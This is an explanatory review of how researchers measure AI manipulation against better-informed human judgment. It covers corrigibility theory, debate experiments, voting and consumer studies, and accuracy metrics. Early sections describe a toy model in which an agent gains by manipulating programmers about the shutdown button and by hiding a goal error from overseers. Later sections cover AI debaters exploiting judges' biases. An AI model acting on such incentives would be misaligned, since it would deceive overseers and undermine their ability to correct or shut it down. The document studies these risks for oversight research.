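# Measuring AI manipulation against better-informed human judgment

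## What is being measured and why informed judges stand in for ideal ones

An artificial intelligence (AI) system manipulates a person when it changes what the person believes or chooses by bypassing or impairing that person's reasoning. Researchers try to measure this by having people talk to an AI system or read its arguments, then decide a question, and comparing their decisions with a standard. In principle, the standard would be idealized judgment, meaning what the same person would conclude with full information and sound reflection, but nobody can observe that. Experimenters usually substitute the verdict of people who know more or have had longer to think, or they use a question with a known answer.

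The problem matters most for overseers, the people responsible for checking, correcting or approving what an AI system does. Overseers correct a system only after noticing a fault, and a good deal of what they know about a capable system comes from its own reports and explanations. If those distort their judgment, overseers can fail to see a reason to shut the system down, even when the off switch works.

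### A rule against manipulating the overseer

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned this worry into a requirement. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and set four minimum conditions. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any systems it builds.

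The ban on manipulation has to be explicit because, on their analysis, most goals give a capable system a reason to break it. Suppose a system maximizes one score and learns that its programmers meant it to maximize another. The programmers will want to rewrite it if they discover the mistake. The rewritten system would do badly on the original score, so the current system can do better on that score by hiding the mistake from them.

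A toy model in the paper makes the incentive exact. The agent acts, the programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the agent scores by its ordinary goal; if they press it, the agent collects a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down. Say the ordinary course of action is worth $v$ when nobody presses the button, and the chance of nobody pressing is $p$. A manipulative action costs the agent $\chi$ of that value and raises the chance by $\delta$. Manipulation then pays whenever

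$$\delta\,(v-\chi-c) > p\,\chi .$$

With the invented values $v=10$, $\chi=1$, $p=0.5$, $\delta=0.4$ and $c=0$, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 0.5, and manipulation raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 8.1. With $c=10$, the left side is negative and the incentive disappears. With $c=20$, the agent can instead raise its expected score by manipulating people into pressing the button. The agent can therefore have an incentive to tamper with people's beliefs even though its goal doesn't refer to them.

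Setting $c$ equal to the best ordinary score available removes both temptations in this simple case, but it gives the agent no reason to keep people well informed. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make that point about all methods that leave an agent indifferent to its instructions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judged that researchers had made little progress since 2015 on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

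Soares and colleagues rejected penalizing manipulation directly, because the penalty would give an agent an incentive to find exotic ways of affecting people's beliefs that the penalty's definition misses. The same argument applies to measurement. Measuring where people's judgments end up might detect a trick that nobody has described yet, which a checklist of forbidden tactics would miss.

Carey and Everitt take roughly that route. They call an overseer vigilant if the overseer asks for shutdown whenever, given what the overseer can observe, letting the system continue looks worse in expectation than stopping it. A system under proper control must keep its overseer vigilant. Because the definition concerns behaviour and consequences, a tester can apply it without inspecting the system's internals. They concede that this definition permits some manipulation. A system could cure cancer and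 also manipulate the overseer into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer would let it run because the expected benefits still outweigh the harm.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a heating engineer who earns commission on new boilers wants an owner to replace her old one. The engineer can show her the cracked heat exchanger and two winters of gas bills, and let her work out the cost. Philosophers call this rational persuasion, because she changes her mind only if the evidence holds up under her own scrutiny. The engineer can deceive her by saying that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, knowing that it doesn't. The engineer can also manipulate her without deceiving her. In that case the engineer says nothing false, but talks about the family down the road who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, mentions that the discount ends at five, and waits in her hallway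 while she makes up her mind, so that fear and hurry influence her decision where reasons should.

Persuasion is any influence through communication that changes a belief or a choice, by good means or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, and deception, deliberately causing a false belief, is one way to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, nests the terms in the same way. It calls its measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments could change a mind as easily as manipulative ones. In the boiler case, for example, the owner may buy all three times.

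Where manipulation begins is still in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines consent but agree far less on how to tell whether a given influence is manipulative. Some accounts rest on covertness, such as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. But the engineer in the hallway hides very little, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation, but not a necessary or sufficient one.

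Intent is an even harder criterion to apply. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say a system intends an influence if it can be understood as planning how that influence serves an objective. They add that researchers have no settled way to establish this, partly because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its workings. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) leaves intent out of its definition. An AI manipulates a person, on this definition, if the person's response benefits the AI and the AI has also bypassed the person's deliberation, induced a faulty mental state, or applied pressure. The paper notes that such definitions have a weakness, because nobody has made clear what counts as bypassing deliberation.

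### The counterfactual test and its substitutes

The counterfactual test compares the judgment a person reached after an AI's influence with the judgment the same person would have reached with better information and more reflection. This avoids having to observe the AI bypassing the person's reasoning. There is reason to suspect manipulation if the AI moved the person away from the better-informed judgment, while influence that moved them closer to it looks more like explanation. For the boiler's owner, the better-informed judgment is what she would have decided with a second engineer's report and a free weekend to think it over.

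Carroll and colleagues explain why a simpler baseline, the person's old opinion, fails. People change without any manipulation, and many changes are improvements, as when a news service brings a reader up to date. Estimating what people would have come to think with no AI present can correct for ordinary drift, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad.

Checking whether the AI told the truth fails as well. The LessWrong forum post *how much can value learning be disentangled* observes that an honest explainer simplifies, omits details and chooses what to emphasize, just as a skilled manipulator does. It concludes that only the listener's final understanding separates the two. A commenter replied with a case in which even testing the listener's understanding is too weak. A gambler believes that machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2. They actually pay 1/2 and 2/3, so the gambler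 is too hopeful about both but rightly prefers B. An adviser shows the gambler a long run of genuine results from B and none from A. The gambler's estimate for B drops to about 2/3 while the estimate for A stays at 1, so the gambler's beliefs become more accurate but lead to a switch to the worse machine. The counterfactual test detects this manipulation, because a gambler who had seen results from both machines would have stayed with B.

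Nobody can run the test as stated, because the same person cannot answer a question both with and without the AI's influence, and no one has full information. The ideal may also not be well defined. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell described it as the answer people would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call that end state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubted that this process would lead real people, whose judgments mix reasoning with much else, to one definite answer.

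Experimenters therefore use an informed benchmark, an observable stand-in for idealized judgment. They check a judge's decision against it, where the judge is the person (or, in some experiments, a weaker AI model) who must decide a question after hearing from an AI. The cleanest benchmark is a known answer that the experimenter has and the judge lacks. For questions with no settled answer, experimenters can turn to an expert with the specialist knowledge the judge lacks. They can also give other judges more time to reduce snap judgments, more evidence such as the document the AI was describing, or assistance such as a second adviser who looks for flaws in the AI's case.

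Only comparison with the known answer directly tests whether a judgment is true. All the other comparisons rely on the conclusions of better-equipped people, who may share the original judge's blind spots. They are also different people from the judge, which matters little on factual questions, where everyone is after the same answer, but more on questions of value. Irving and Askell expected people to go on disagreeing about good and bad even at reflective equilibrium, so a stranger's well-informed verdict may not be the one this particular judge would have reached.

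### Irving and Askell's proposal to study human judges

Much of the experimental work that uses such benchmarks follows a programme that Irving and Askell laid out in 2019. Developers train AI systems on human judgments of which answers are better, and Irving and Askell argued that nobody knew how good those judgments were. An AI trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from what people rate highly, so it could learn to give plausible wrong answers without intending to deceive anyone. They called for social scientists to study how easily people fall for such answers, since that is a question about people.

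Their main example was debate, a procedure in which two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy, since an opponent who knows as much as the liar can expose the lie. Later experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no opponent. Irving and Askell suspected that whether debate works depends on the judge's ability. Above some threshold, the judge gets better answers than they could reach alone, and below it, the debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases. They regarded even the threshold as an intuition and left the question of which side people fall on to experiments.

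AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so the proposal was to have people play their part. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater lied about it, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won in informal play, but this result was given little weight. A judge could catch a human liar by giving each side fifteen seconds to name details of the picture, because it is hard to invent details that quickly. An AI might not find it hard. People no longer need to stand in for AI systems, and Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants using a single language model, Gemini 3 Pro.

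The essay's advice on choosing questions has held up better. The experimenter must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. To find good judges, the essay suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or recognized experts. These are effectively informed benchmarks, though the essay doesn't use that term. It also raised the question of whether teams judge better than individuals. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this by sorting people who had watched the same debate into artificial groups of three, then applying a majority vote and a confidence-weighted vote.

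Experiments in this field require questions with known answers, but developers want human judgment for questions with no other source of truth. If they had another source, they would train on it directly. The experiments therefore take place where the method is least needed, and whether their results hold elsewhere is a question of external validity. Irving and Askell worried chiefly about false comfort, where judges do well in an experiment only because the people playing the liars were bad at lying.

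### Reading a gap from the benchmark

Manipulation would make judges who hear an AI's case do worse than judges who have the source document. The same gap would appear if the AI reasoned openly but was mistaken, or if the judges skimmed the text just to get paid.

Irving and Askell found another cause in an informal trial. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never corrected the mistake because they didn't know what the judge was thinking. The liar had won by the benchmark, but it would be a stretch to call this manipulation. When they let a judge ask questions throughout a second debate, all the judges identified the truthful side.

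So the gap is evidence of manipulation rather than a definition of it, and the evidence is stronger when the study design rules out more of the other explanations. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards instead of a conversation, and slanted the cards toward one option just as they had told the AI to favour one side. One-sided information alone therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups, though either persuasion or manipulation in the conversation still could.

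Manipulation can also leave no gap, as when an engineer frightens the owner into replacing a boiler that really was about to fail. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation of that kind as a harm in itself. They measured how often the model used manipulative cues separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, and the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change.

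## How political scientists and economists estimated informed choices

Elections posed the same problem decades before AI systems could argue with people. Voters choose with partial information, and candidates often have reason to be vague about their positions. In 1983, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge proposed a standard for judging voters' choices, which Althaus takes up in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). By this standard, people's interests lie in "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". Perfect information includes what they would learn by living through the results of each choice.

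The choices people would make if they were informed are very close to idealized judgment, and neither can be observed. Researchers approximated these choices either by giving those people better information or by finding better-informed people who resembled them.

### A second look at the same vote

In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) counted a vote as correct if the voter would have cast the same vote with full information. They built a mock presidential campaign to measure how often people vote correctly.

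*Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) describes the usual set-up. Eligible voters answered questions about their politics, then followed a primary between invented candidates on a computer. Labels such as a candidate's stand on defence spending scrolled down the screen, six at a time. Clicking on a label opened the text behind it, but the rest kept scrolling, so reading about one candidate meant missing something about another. The primary lasted 22 minutes and was interrupted by ten short advertisements, after which the participants voted.

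In some of the experiments, participants could also reconsider their votes. They received briefing books on two candidates, the one they had voted for and one other, according to the Rutgers University profile *Richard Lau*. In a four-candidate primary, the computer picked a rival whose views closely resembled those of the voter's choice. The researchers encouraged people to change their minds without embarrassment, and counted a vote as correct if the voter stood by it. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, by Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, reports that about two-thirds did. A later book chapter by Lau and Redlawsk puts the figure at 70 percent.

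The design assumes that a voter's verdict after reading everything is her own better judgment. Lau and colleagues consider this easy to justify, because the voters themselves decide whether they chose well, so no one else's tastes affect the benchmark. But she reads the briefing books after making up her mind, and may read them to defend her vote. Telling her that switching is fine reduces embarrassment but does little to stop her first impression from colouring what she reads next. This is a serious weakness for studying manipulation, because a skilled manipulator will have supplied that first impression. The choice of a similar rival creates the opposite problem, since it makes switching easy, and a switch between two similar candidates hardly shows that the first vote was a bad one.

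The second look also takes a lot of laboratory time, and Lau and Redlawsk included it in only two of their studies. So they built a quicker measure. It scores each attribute of a candidate from −1 (as bad as possible by the voter's own standards) to +1, then averages the attributes that mattered to her, defined as those she looked up for at least two candidates. Experts rated where the candidates stood on the issues. Suppose a voter compared two candidates on crime and defence. If A scores +1 and −0.5, and B scores +0.2 and +0.6, the averages are 0.25 and 0.4, and B is her correct vote even if she chose A.

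The simpler measure agreed with the voters' own second judgments in a little over 74 percent of cases, with a correlation of about 0.61. Lau and Redlawsk also applied a version of it to surveys from real elections, and the results were plausible. Correct voting was more common when there were only two serious candidates, when those two differed more in ideology, and when campaign money was more evenly spread. They estimated that about 75 percent of votes in recent presidential elections were correct.

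In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels objects that the measure is undemanding because it takes each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and view of the candidates' performance as given, although any of these may be mistaken. Lau and colleagues made that choice deliberately. They call the measure "naive" because it relies on the voter's own values and her own sense of which issues matter, and they use experts only to determine the candidates' actual positions. The measure therefore would not detect a campaign that changed what a voter wanted without misleading her about who offered it. A benchmark of this kind would likewise miss an AI system that changed people's priorities.

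In the mock campaigns, Lau and Redlawsk studied mental shortcuts, such as relying on endorsements or a candidate's party. Heavy use of shortcuts raised the probability of a correct vote by 20 percent among politically sophisticated participants but lowered it by almost 21 percent among unsophisticated ones. This result bears on Irving and Askell's guess that debate helps capable judges and exploits weak ones. Since the same cue can inform some judges and mislead others, the average effect over all judges may be near zero even when the effect on each group is large.

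### Deliberative polling

James Fishkin, a political scientist, proposed giving a sample of the public the conditions to form a considered opinion. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample, then send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and draft questions, which they ask experts and politicians from opposing sides. At the end, they answer the original interview questions again.

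The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in 1994, where about 300 people discussed crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. At a later American event, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without deliberating, to account for opinion changes that would have happened anyway. The policy views of deliberators from different parties moved closer together.

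Treating the final answers as the public's better judgment assumes that the weekend improved people's thinking and did not just steer it. The briefing materials could steer participants even if they are accurate. For example, a booklet on crime that opens with the cost of prisons will produce different revised opinions from one that opens with victims. Fishkin addresses this concern with procedural safeguards: an advisory group with members from opposing sides vets the materials, the expert panels are balanced, and participants choose what to ask. These safeguards protect against a slant that one of the sides can recognize, but they can do little about an omission that all sides share.

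Group pressure may also cause change, since people may drift toward whoever talks most confidently. Moderators try to prevent anyone from dominating, and participants fill in the final questionnaire privately, so they at least don't have to agree in public. Later AI experiments use the same basic idea of improving the conditions of judgment when they give judges more time, a web search or an assistant. They also raise the same question of who chose the improvements.

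### Estimating a fully informed electorate

No experimenter can send a hundred million voters to a weekend of briefings. Bartels instead estimated from surveys how they would have voted, in *Uninformed votes* (1996), which covers the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The method compares well-informed and poorly informed voters who are otherwise alike, and then assigns everyone the voting pattern of the well-informed. In a simplified form, the model is

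$$\Pr(\text{Democratic vote})=\Phi\big[(1-k)\,x\beta_0+k\,x\beta_1\big].$$

Here $x$ stands for a voter's characteristics, such as age, income, education, race and religion, and $k$ is how well informed the voter is, from 0 to 1. The coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe how those characteristics relate to the vote among the least and best informed voters, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Setting $k=1$ for everyone simulates a fully informed electorate. If 60 percent of poorly informed union members vote Democratic and 75 percent of otherwise similar well-informed ones do, the simulation gives every such union member a 75 percent chance of voting Democratic.

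Individual votes deviated from these estimates by about ten percentage points on average, which Bartels describes as roughly halfway between fully informed voting and a coin flip. These errors did not cancel out across millions of voters, as they would have if each person had erred independently. The popular vote differed from the fully informed estimate by three points on average. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two. Voters who see the same advertisement tend to make the same mistake, and many people consulting one AI model would similarly not err independently.

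Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied this kind of simulation to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys. Althaus found that opinion polls often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because some social groups know more about politics than others.

These estimates depend on well-informed voters being a good guide to what less informed but otherwise similar voters would think after learning more. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in temperament or values, and controlling for demographics such as age and income won't remove those differences. The model then counts the effects of temperament or values as effects of information. It also provides no independent standard for what an informed preference should be, so almost any difference between the groups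 can be interpreted as an effect of ignorance.

Bartels defends comparing uninformed voters with similar but better-informed people mainly on the grounds that the alternative was worse. Other scholars had argued that shortcuts let uninformed voters choose sensibly, but they had no objective way to tell a reliable shortcut from an unreliable one. The comparison at least tests their claim. That defence seems fair, but Bartels also gives evidence against treating the better-informed people in this benchmark as neutral judges. In a 1988 survey, a majority of strong Democrats said that inflation had worsened under Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. Bartels reports that such partisan errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics.

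### What experts buy for themselves

Shopping is a clearer case, because some products are physically the same and differ mostly in their packaging. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own for $1.99, with the same active ingredient at the same dose. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues studied what people who understand this buy for themselves. They matched household purchase records with information on the shoppers' occupations and product knowledge.

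Pharmacists chose the national brand of headache remedy 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average consumer. For pantry staples such as salt and sugar, the share of spending that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among demographically similar people who weren't chefs. Experts' purchases are in one way a better benchmark than their advice, because experts pay for what they buy and have no client to impress.

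The benchmark works if an ordinary shopper who knew what a pharmacist knows would buy what a pharmacist buys. That may not hold if their preferences differ. A chef may care less about a familiar label because she cooks for a living, and a nervous patient may get enough comfort from a brand she trusts that paying the extra four dollars isn't a mistake. The economists address this by comparing people with similar incomes and other characteristics, and by starting with products for which preferences should matter little. When they extended the analysis to 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, they concluded that misinformation explained a sizable share of the price premium for health brands but much less of it for most food and drink. The objection about preferences is also strongest for food and drink, because competing brands, such as two colas, can taste different.

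Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), accounted for taste more directly in a study of sugary drinks. They surveyed households about how much they liked the drinks, what they knew about nutrition and how much trouble they had with self-control. After adjusting for stated tastes, they estimated that the average household would drink roughly a third less if it had a dietitian's knowledge and no self-control problems. This is better than assuming that dietitians share everyone else's tastes, but it relies on people reporting their tastes accurately. Some AI experiments avoid this problem by assigning participants their preferences, so that the experimenter knows which option suits them.

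### One choice in plain and obscure terms

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2022), used people's own valuations instead of experts. They asked each person to value the same financial asset twice, once described in simple terms and once in terms that required working out compound interest. For example, $20 payable in 35 days is the same asset, to within a cent, as $10 that grows by 2 percent a day for 35 days before being paid out. If someone would give up $17 today for the first but only $12 for the second, the $5 gap measures how badly she misunderstood the harder description.

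The size of the gap matters more than its direction. Suppose a lesson on compound interest leads her to offer $22 for the second version. She has moved in the direction the teacher wanted and may score better on a quiz, but her offer is still off by $5. Ambuehl and colleagues found a similar failure when they compared two forms of financial education. The two looked equally beneficial by the usual measures, which are financial knowledge and movement in the expected direction, but only one reduced the average severity of people's errors. An AI adviser that corrects a bias by overshooting would also look good on these measures.

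The method assumes that she understands the simple version and has no reason to care about the wording when the money is identical. Her simple choice may also be a poor one, perhaps because she is too impatient to wait five weeks for anything. The economists accept this, but argue that impatience affects both valuations, so the difference between them can still be read as the loss from misunderstanding, even though neither valuation is ideal. The method also needs an exact plain-language equivalent of the hard question. One exists for questions about compound interest, but usually not for an overseer's question of whether a long piece of code is safe.

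## How the gap is turned into a number

Most AI experiments use questions with two possible answers, and the experimenter knows which is right. Researchers summarize the judges' decisions in several ways, and the same results can look like a success or a failure depending on the summary used.

In a hypothetical experiment, judges answer yes-or-no questions about a long engineering report that they haven't read. On their own they can only guess, and 50 percent are correct. An AI system that has read the report then argues for one answer, which the experimenter picks by tossing a coin. The share of judges who are correct rises to 80 percent when the AI argues for the true answer and falls to 40 percent when it argues for the false one. In a separate group of judges who also read the report, 90 percent are correct whichever side the AI takes.

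### Accuracy and truth advantage

Let $a$ be the share of judges who are correct after the AI argues for the true answer, and $b$ the share who are correct after it argues for the false one. Judge accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the known answer. Since the coin gives each side half the questions,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{0.8+0.4}{2}=60\%.$$

The judges do ten points better than they did by guessing, even though the AI argues for a falsehood half the time.

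Truth advantage is how much more often an adviser wins a judge over when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. When the AI argues for the false answer, the judges it wins over are those who get the question wrong, a share of $1-b$, or 60 percent. So

$$\text{truth advantage}=a-(1-b)=0.8-0.6=20\text{ points}.$$

When there are two possible answers and a fair coin decides which one the adviser argues for, accuracy equals 50 percent plus half the truth advantage, so either number can be calculated from the other. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested for a truth advantage in conversations about science, logic and probability and found only limited evidence of one. They recorded whether the adviser persuaded the participant and how far the participant's confidence moved toward the adviser's answer.

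The share of judges who choose the false answer after the AI argues for it has to be compared with the share who would have chosen it anyway. In the example, those shares are 60 and 50 percent, so the argument lowers accuracy by ten points. This is a net figure. The AI may have talked 10 percent of the judges out of the right answer, or it may have talked 30 percent out of it while its weak arguments pushed another 20 percent from the false answer to the right one. Akbulut and colleagues separated such cases by recording each participant's initial belief and counting a flip only among people who had started out opposed to the AI's side.

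### Lean effect

The lean effect is the difference in how often people choose an option when the AI favours it and when the AI favours the alternative. Judges in the example choose the true answer 80 percent of the time when the AI supports it and 40 percent when the AI supports the other one:

$$\text{lean effect}=a-b=0.8-0.4=40\text{ points}.$$

Judges choose the false answer 60 percent of the time with the AI's support and 20 percent without it, so the calculation gives the same 40 points.

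An experimenter can measure a lean effect without a known answer by randomly assigning the AI to favour one of two reasonable options and seeing how many people follow. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method with professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* because the usual measures of overreliance assume that one of the choices is wrong.

However, the lean effect doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. For example, judges might be correct 95 percent of the time after a second AI argues for the truth and 55 percent of the time after it argues for the falsehood. With a third AI, the figures might be 60 and 20 percent. Both AIs have a lean effect of 40 points, but judges' average accuracy is 75 percent with the second and only 40 percent, worse than guessing, with the third. Reporting the truth advantage $T$ together with the lean effect $L$ avoids this ambiguity, because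 readers can recover both original figures from $a=(1+T+L)/2$ and $b=(1+T-L)/2$.

Some researchers report the lean effect as the whole difference between the two sides, and others report half that difference, which is roughly how far the AI moved people from where they would have been without a push. In the example, 70 percent of judges end up agreeing with the AI, averaged over the two sides. That is 20 points above the 50 percent expected by chance, or half the full lean effect of 40 points.

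Two studies from October 2026 show how misleading a direct comparison can be. At Brown University, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far manipulative rhetoric shifted judges toward the side using it. They defined the shift as

$$\Delta=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta)-\sigma(\alpha-\beta)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how often judges choose one of the debaters when neither uses the rhetoric, $\beta$ is the effect of the rhetoric, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Their estimate was 8.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Herdağdelen and colleagues reported the whole difference for their analysts, which was 72 points. On the same scale the debate result is about 17 points, so the analysts' effect was about four times as large, whereas the published figures suggest eight.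 The designs differ too, since the judges at Brown heard an opponent reply and the analysts did not.

A third way of reporting the analysts' result makes it look larger still. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) leads with the 86 percent of decisions in which the analysts went with the AI's assigned preference. The 72-point figure describes the same choices, since it is the 86 percent that followed the AI minus the 14 percent that went against it. The 86 percent is also 36 points above the 50 percent expected by chance.

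### The gap from the informed benchmark

The informed benchmark in the example is the 90 percent accuracy of the judges who read the report. Judges who heard the AI argue for the truth fall 10 points short of it, and those who heard the AI argue for the falsehood fall 50 points short:

$$0.9-a=10\text{ points},\qquad 0.9-b=50\text{ points}.$$

Judges who heard the AI's false argument were 50 points below the benchmark, but the argument caused only 10 points of that gap. Judges who heard nothing were already 40 points below because they hadn't read the report. The AI's true argument closed 30 of those 40 points. An experiment that compares judges who heard the AI only with an informed group can't separate the harm the AI does from the ignorance that was there before, so it also needs a group that decides without the AI.

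The average of the two gaps is 30 points. That number is hard to interpret because most of it comes from the questions where the AI argued for the falsehood, and the experimenter chose how many of those to include.

### Measures that use confidence

Accuracy treats a judge who is 51 percent sure of the right answer the same as one who is 99 percent sure. If judges state probabilities, experimenters can measure smaller changes of mind with log-odds. For a probability $p$ on the true answer, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50 percent and rises without limit as $p$ approaches 100 percent. The change caused by the AI is

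$$\Delta_{\text{log-odds}}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the judge's probability before hearing the AI and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. Suppose every judge in the example gives the true answer a probability of 50 percent at the start, 80 percent after a true argument and 40 percent after a false one. The changes are $+1.39$ and $-0.41$, for an average gain of 0.49.

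Log-odds suit this purpose because evidence of a given strength always adds the same amount. A clue that is four times as likely to turn up if the answer is true as if it is false adds 1.39, whether it takes a judge from 50 to 80 percent or from 80 to 94. But the scale gives a lot of weight to people who express near-certainty, and a stated probability of 100 percent would make the average infinite. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats anything above 99 percent as 99 and anything below 1 percent as 1. A judge who goes from 50 percent to complete certainty then adds 4.6 to the total, more than three judges who go from 50 to 80 combined. With a limit of 99.9 percent, the same judge would add 6.9.

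The Brier score is a gentler alternative. It squares the distance between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better and no single answer can dominate. It can also rank groups differently than accuracy does. Recchia and colleagues showed half their participants an AI's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the AI. These participants were right 73 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But their Brier scores were clearly worse, at 0.376 against 0.329, because seeing both arguments had made their stated confidence less reliable.

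Some studies compare groups with an odds ratio. If a share $p$ of the people who talked to the AI do something, and a share $c$ of a control group do it, then

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{c/(1-c)}.$$

In the example, 80 percent of judges given a true argument chose the right answer, compared with 50 percent of judges who decided alone. The odds ratio is $(0.8/0.2)/(0.5/0.5)=4$, though the share of judges who were right was only 1.6 times as large. When an outcome is rare, a rise from 1 percent to just under 4 percent also gives an odds ratio of 4.

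The odds ratio also depends on what the control group did. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, a ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the one-sided information cards. If such cards had also brought the judges in the example to 80 percent, the ratio would be 1 even though the AI had moved people by 30 points.

### When the AI is usually right

When researchers toss a coin to assign the AI a side, its advice is right half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores only 50 percent. Recchia and colleagues point out that this design leaves out a risk in real oversight, where an overseer who knows that a system is usually right may defer to it when it is wrong.

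If the AI is right on a share $q$ of the questions, judges' accuracy becomes

$$\text{accuracy}(q)=q\,a+(1-q)\,b.$$

| How often the AI is right | Judges who hear the AI | Simple deference to the AI | Judges who read the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| 95% | 78% | 95% | 90% |

The judges become more accurate as the AI improves, but once it is right more than two-thirds of the time, they would do better to always accept its recommendation. When the AI is right 75 percent of the time, a researcher could truthfully report either that talking to it raised the judges' accuracy from 50 to 70 percent or that human judgment lowered accuracy from the AI's 75 percent to 70 percent.

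Recchia and colleagues obtained almost these numbers from real people. They gave 192 participants questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and arranged for the AI to answer exactly three of every four correctly. Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the AI, significantly below the AI's 75 percent.

The table assumes that judges react to each argument the same way no matter how reliable the AI is. In practice, judges who learn that an AI is usually right will probably trust it more, which would raise $a$ and lower $b$. In the extreme case, they always defer to it, so $a=1$ and $b=0$.

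Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, which an overseer may not want. Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and the judges wrongly overrule 19 of those correct answers and catch 2 of the 5 mistakes. The judges' accuracy is then 78 percent, lower than the AI's 95 percent. They are still well worth having if each wrongly overruled answer takes an hour to recheck and each mistake they caught would have let a dangerous fault into a power station.

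A very reliable AI creates a problem for the informed benchmark too. In the last row of the table, the AI is right more often than the judges who read the report. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the AI is right and they are wrong on 9.5 percent of questions, and the reverse is true on 4.5 percent. So when they disagree, the AI is right about twice as often as the judges. An experimenter who doesn't know the right answers and has to rely on the informed judges would count most of those disagreements against the AI.

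Discernment is a person's ability to accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A simple measure is

$$\text{discernment}=\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})-\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

For the judges in the example, discernment is $80-60=20$ points, calculated the same way as the truth advantage. The two can differ in real studies because the wrong advice comes from different sources. An experimenter measures a truth advantage by having the AI argue both sides of the same questions. Discernment often concerns the AI's own mistakes, which may fall on questions that people also find hard.

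An AI's own mistakes are also harder to label. Recchia and colleagues asked the AI each question in advance and labeled it right or wrong based on that reply. They later examined 72 conversations in which a participant had reached the right answer although the AI's earlier reply had been wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had argued for the right answer. Counting these as cases of resisting bad advice would overstate the participants' discernment.

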